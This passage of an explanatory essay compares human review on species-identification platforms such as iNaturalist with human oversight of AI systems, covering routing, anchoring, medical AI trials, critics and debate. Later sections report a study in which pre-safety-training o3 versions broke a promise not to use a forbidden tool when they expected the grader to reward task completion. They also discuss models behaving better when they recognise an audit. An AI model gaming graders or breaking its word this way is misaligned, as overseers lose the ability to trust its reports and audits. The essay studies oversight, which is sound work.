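The tasks help explain why. When an AI has to judge whether a sentence is accurate or inaccurate, confidence near 50% means it is close to guessing at random, so a person with a search engine has a good chance of doing better. But when GPT-5-mini is unsure about a graduate-level chemistry question, an untrained person usually doesn't know the answer either. On the 11 low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the human majority and the AI both scored zero.

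Results on FACTS Search, the source most like the DeepMind task, support this explanation. Routing raised accuracy there by 1.6 points, the same as in the first study, although this gain amounted to only three questions.

The confidence scores were also less informative in the second study, especially on deception. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating the two. The best method scored about 0.81 on questions from all the sources combined, but all 39 methods scored close to 0.5 on the deception transcripts.

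Better calibration can't fix this, because routing requires scores that differ between right and wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on about 77% of the deception transcripts. If it had reported 77% confidence on every one, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used the scores to decide which transcripts to send to people.

Even a score that does this may not be enough. A model can be right to be less confident about Humanity's Last Exam than about long stories, but that doesn't tell us where people would do better. For that, we need the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on a given kind of case, and the AI's confidence only estimates its own accuracy.

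The overall gap in skill between the human majority and the AI was also wider in the second study, at 19 points compared with 7 in the first. Newer models have since outperformed both AIs, so the gap between untrained raters and the best models is probably wider now. Experts might do much better than the Prolific participants on the science questions, but neither study tested experts as raters.

### A hundred earlier experiments

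*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found a similar dependence on relative skill. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in total. The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

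| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better one alone. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers reached 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good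 at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This also helps explain why routing came before assistance in the DeepMind study. The AI did better than people over the full set of sentences, even when people had assistance on all of them. Routing picked out a group of sentences on which people were better, and on those the right kind of assistance could make people and the AI together better than the AI alone.

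In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as on iNaturalist. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But an average can hide opposite effects, as it did for the raters who saw the AI's full reasoning.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found one such pattern. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, g was +0.3, though the interval, −0.18 to +0.48, included zero. People may need to find out when an AI's convincing explanations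 are wrong before they can use them well. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Reviewers who answer before seeing the machine's answer can't anchor on it, at least until they can revise their own. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested this order with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. About half worked alone. The others listed up to three possible diagnoses for a written case, saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then change their answers.

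The correct diagnosis was among the final answers 57.5% of the time in the AI group and 37.2% of the time in the group without AI. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so fewer of them were at risk.

Under-reliance was the larger problem. Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right. Committing to an answer first may have made them reluctant to change it, but the trial can't show this because no group saw the suggestion first.

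The first answers in the AI group were also right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who worked alone. The gap may be partly chance, but doctors who know help is coming may also put less effort into a first attempt. If so, their first answers are a poor guide to what they could do unaided.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared seeing an AI's analysis before answering with seeing it afterwards, in a randomized trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Since the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, anchoring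 on its analysis would usually have helped.

Having doctors answer first also created a new problem. They pasted their answers into the chat, and these often influenced the model's analysis, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, its list included all three diagnoses that doctors in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time. The kidney trial avoided this problem by preparing GPT-5's suggestions in advance.

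A first answer can also help decide who needs a suggestion. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study of 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI assistance because they gave it too little weight. The assistance helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

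Software can also combine answers that a person and a model gave independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes.

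## Where does the comparison with AI oversight break down?

The case for learning from the platforms is strong because they and AI developers are both short of human attention, and in both settings seeing a machine's answer can lead reviewers to accept its mistakes.

The platforms also operate at a scale that no experiment matches. Jain and colleagues worked with 1,918 sentences, while iNaturalist holds more than 610 million images, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. People have been arguing over the names on those images for years, and some problems appear only at that size or after that long. It takes hundreds of lion photographs to find twenty caracals among them, and it takes several versions of a model for a wrong name to pass from reviewers to the model and back, as may have happened with *Sinea*. An afternoon's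 experiment would also never reveal a reviewer who deletes their own identifications whenever a "blind agreer" copies them.

Several of the lessons are arithmetic, such as the fact that a copied vote adds little information, so they hold whatever people are judging. But the numbers in the formulas can vary widely, and sometimes nobody can measure them.

### A species has a right answer

*New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system misidentified a small marsupial photographed by a camera trap in Colombia. Users had told the system the location and described the animal's movement, face and tail, but it proposed *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that isn't known to live in Colombia. An expert, Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, settled the question by identifying the animal as *Metachirus myosuros*, a kind of opossum.

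Some photographs don't show enough to identify the species, but the animal still belongs to one. Many questions about AI behaviour have no correct answer of this kind. Suppose a chatbot urges a user to leave a secure job, and three of five raters call the reply manipulative while two disagree. If they had split that way over two ladybird species, at least two of them would be wrong. Here, all five may have understood the reply and disagree about how hard a chatbot should push, which an expert couldn't settle for them.

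All the platform methods that need ground truth work less well when nobody agrees which judgements of an AI's replies are correct. An audit then has nothing to compare the accepted verdict with. Pl@ntNet can recognise a specialist by counting the species she has named correctly, but a developer can't count the replies a rater has judged correctly without that agreement. A rater whom the others often outvote may be careless or may hold a reasonable minority view, and her votes look the same in both cases.

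The platforms face a small version of this problem when they decide how much editing a photograph can take before it stops being evidence. iNaturalist and eBird, a site for bird records, both want accurate pictures but set different limits. iNaturalist accepts AI noise reduction and asks users to vote on whether a picture accurately depicts the organism. eBird accepts AI noise reduction only at very low levels, because even the default settings are likely to add false detail.

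Galaxy Zoo's practice of predicting how volunteers' votes will split, rather than a single winning answer, transfers better to AI oversight. A developer could record that raters divided three to two. Galaxy Zoo also asks narrow questions, which would help with the chatbot. "Did the reply say anything false?" and "Did it leave out a risk the user had asked about?" are much closer to questions about ladybirds than "Was it manipulative?" is. For factual tasks, such as checking the dose of a drug, the platforms' lessons about measuring accuracy still apply.

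### A name is easier to check than a program

An iNaturalist reviewer compares one picture with one name. Someone rating an AI's work may have to judge two thousand lines of code, or a long series of actions by an agent, and then choose between "approve" and "reject". With only two options, agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they are right, because two raters who are both wrong will always agree.

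Suppose two reviewers are each right with probability h and make independent errors, and that their errors are spread evenly over k wrong answers. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

h² / (h² + (1 − h)² / k)

If each answer has a 70% chance of being right (h = 70%) and there are 20 wrong names to choose from, two matching answers are right 99% of the time. With only one wrong answer available, they are right 84% of the time. Having many possible wrong names is partly why the museum visitors on MammalWeb were so reliable when they agreed with the model. But two people who miss the same bug will also agree, and their approvals won't reveal it.

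The fault may not lie in any single step either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used a coding test in which a model must promise its supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. If the model then uses the tool, the edit looks ordinary, and a reviewer has to know about the earlier promise to see what is wrong.

Routing therefore becomes harder. A system can send a rater the four doubtful claims from a page about a drug, because each can be checked more or less on its own. But suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. A system that flags steps below 90% confidence would flag none of them, yet there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Splitting the work into smaller questions doesn't always help, as the deception transcripts in the study by Xu and colleagues showed.

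The lessons about counting votes and sending doubtful cases to people therefore apply less well to long outputs, but the warning about visible answers still applies in full. If people defer more when an answer is harder to check, they should defer more when reviewing a long program than when identifying a bee in a photograph.

### Reviewers who know less than the model

On the platforms, someone who knows more than the model can often make the final decision. The Colombian opossum error shows that this is still true of some general-purpose systems in 2026, though we can't infer from one error how common such errors are. People who rate language models often know less than the model. In the two studies that routed questions between people and an AI, the majority answer from untrained raters was less accurate than the AI's, by 7 points in one study and 19 in the other.

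That reverses the lesson about listening to a lone dissenter. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, so its answer multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9. An expert who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds for their own answer by 19, which outweighs the model. A rater who is right 55% of the time multiplies them by only about 1.2. Two such raters could overrule the model in a simple majority vote, but it would take 11, all disagreeing with it independently, to make their answer the more likely one.

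Sending doubtful cases to people can fail for the same reason. The platforms' shortage of experts, however, applies fully to AI oversight and is probably worse there. A keen beginner on iNaturalist can become useful at identifying local beetles in a year or two. There may be no equivalent training for judging a proof or a piece of biology that few people can follow.

### Models that learn what their graders reward

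iNaturalist's image model can pick up its reviewers' mistakes, but it receives only a picture and has no information about who will check its answer. It gives the same answer whether or not the record later turns up in an audit. This is why a random sample of its answers can show how accurate the rest are.

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call the latter reward-seeking.

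The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore created a conflict between them:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, an OpenAI grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
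2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. A model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the grader wants loops

The documents describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences, so a positive gap means that the model followed the grader's. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have inferred that users shared it and written comprehensions to please them.

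Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The average gap over 14 coding tests grew from the early versions to the late ones. It grew whether the grader was set against the leadership, the users or a made-up European law, while the gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

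The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty, and measured how often the model broke its promise not to use the forbidden tool:

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 16 points for the early version and 78 for the late one. The late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it was trained on any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It largely stopped breaking the promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

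To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this more to that model's training than to the method. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so we can't use them to estimate how often the released o3 would have broken its word. They do show that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it expects the grader to reward, which is never true of iNaturalist's classifier.

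This weakens the lesson that a random audit measures the whole. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks when there is no sign of grading and in 1% when there is. An audit would find an error rate of 1% if the model recognised every audited task, and 5.5% if it recognised half of them. Sampling finished work from ordinary use avoids much of this problem, because the model can't tell in advance which tasks someone will pick. iNaturalist's audits already sample finished work, but staged tests don't.

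The lesson about corrections may even reverse. On the platforms, corrections improve the next version of the model, but Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it more about what graders penalise. A lower error rate in the next audit could then mean that the model has improved, or that it has become better at predicting what auditors will penalise.

### The oriole that became a blackbird

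The platforms' closest equivalent to a misleading answer is an AI-altered photograph. A photographer in central Brazil took a picture of an epaulet oriole, a common local bird, and asked an AI tool to make it "look better". The tool added features of the red-winged blackbird, a North American species. The picture became iNaturalist's first record of a red-winged blackbird in the area, according to the Irish Examiner. Ryan describes the edit as innocent in *The Creatures Born From Code* and reports that the site has since hidden the image.

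Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues including iNaturalist staff used the case as a warning in a July 2026 commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. To try the edit themselves, they gave Google's Gemini 3 another photograph of an epaulet oriole with the prompt "make this look better", and got an almost perfect red-winged blackbird. In the caption, which eBird reprints, they predict that the image would fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers, and comparing the two pictures makes that seem plausible.

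No one was trying to deceive iNaturalist, and the tool had learned nothing about the site's reviewers. It produced a picture meant to please the person who asked for it, at the expense of accuracy. Reviewers who name the altered bird a red-winged blackbird describe the picture correctly but misidentify the actual bird. The platforms usually correct mistakes by adding more or better reviewers, but that fails when the evidence itself is wrong. Even the best ornithologist on the site would see the same false markings, so more reviewers, Pl@ntNet's weights, or a blind audit would not help.

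Reviewers are less likely to question an edit that changes one local species into another than a photograph of a North American bird in Brazil. eBird gives the example of a grasshopper sparrow whose photograph went through an AI enhancement tool. The tool removed the food from the bird's bill, invented a new lower bill and added a dark stripe on the face that the species doesn't have. eBird says its curators could find such a change very hard to detect.

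Completely invented animals are rarer, but they are becoming more convincing. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) documents a second AI-generated mantis on iNaturalist, much more plausible than the first, which had obviously impossible anatomy. Anderson, a mantis specialist with more than 26,000 identifications on the site, noticed that the head, antennae and body pattern were wrong, but few insect groups have such an expert checking uploads.

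Nobody knows how many AI-generated images these platforms hold. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* reports that researchers have found several hundred suspect images on iNaturalist, the Brazilian site WikiAves and the Macaulay Library, which holds eBird's media. Users have flagged about 1,400 images on iNaturalist for AI use, roughly 600 of them as fully generated. That is about two in a million, but it counts only images that somebody noticed. If the true number were a hundred times higher, a random audit of 10,000 images would still include only two or three AI images, and the validators might well accept them.

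The platforms have responded with new labels. Under iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*, users can flag a picture that is wholly or mostly AI-generated. The site then hides the picture and downgrades the record to "casual", which keeps it out of the research data. Users can also vote that a real photograph has been edited too heavily to be accurate evidence, which also downgrades the record to "casual". eBird labels "over-edited" pictures but leaves them public, and it hides "artificial" ones. It may hide the whole account of someone who deliberately submits fakes.

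Lees and colleagues also want the platforms to authenticate images and check their metadata, the technical details a camera stores with a picture. eBird already asks contributors to preserve these details because it may need them later. These measures shift some of the checking from the species name to the origin of the picture. AI oversight also needs checks on where evidence comes from. Quoted evidence helped the raters in the DeepMind study, but a rater who sees an invented quote is in the same position as a reviewer who sees the altered oriole.

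### Critics and debate

Some reviewers know less than the model they are checking, and some face a model that has learned to produce answers they like. To help them, AI researchers have proposed using a critic, a model that points out faults in another model's answer. Checking a reported fault is often easier than finding it. A beginner who can't identify a bee may still be able to confirm that a stripe is missing.

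In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with the model reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs. The model's comments are still suggestions, so a reviewer can over-rely on them as she can on a species name suggested by an identification platform.

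The other method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Debate is meant to use reward-seeking, because each debater earns its reward by exposing the other's mistakes. This works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If a confident tone impresses the judges, the debaters will learn to sound confident.

Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), tested debate on questions about stories the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% without any help. The marked quotes helped these judges in roughly the way authenticated photographs would help iNaturalist's reviewers.

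Debate can make a reviewer somewhat more useful when she is missing a document, but there is less evidence that it helps when she couldn't understand the document anyway. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on other tasks. In the later DeepMind study with human raters, a single round of debate brought no clear gain.

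### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the early 1700s, the London chemist James Petiver described a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing. Carl Linnaeus included it in a book of rare insects in 1763. Later, the Danish insect specialist Johann Christian Fabricius examined the specimen and found that it was a common brimstone with painted wings, as Ryan recounts. He could correct the decades-old mistake because the British Museum still had the butterfly.

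iNaturalist depends on this kind of patience. It can accept a name after two votes because anyone can reopen the question later. Late corrections aren't free even there. Someone may already have used the wrong record in a paper or an environmental assessment, and if a photographer keeps only the AI-altered version of a picture, there is no original to go back to. But one misplaced ladybird does little harm while it waits.

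An AI agent can send an email, transfer money or delete a database. Two raters may agree the next day that it shouldn't have, but their verdict doesn't bring anything back. Checking before the action is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × harm that no later correction can undo > cost of the check, including the delay

Misidentifying a ladybird does almost no harm, so it makes sense to publish the identification first and correct it later. When an AI agent is about to make a large payment, even a small chance of a mistake can justify making it wait. The platforms accept an answer early and leave it open to dissent, and that order has to be reversed for actions like these. It still makes sense for drafts, and for code that a developer can discard before anyone runs it.

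If an agent sends 10 of 1,000 confidential emails to the wrong person, a perfect audit the following week will find all 10. That helps estimate how often the agent makes this mistake, but the wrong people will already have the emails.
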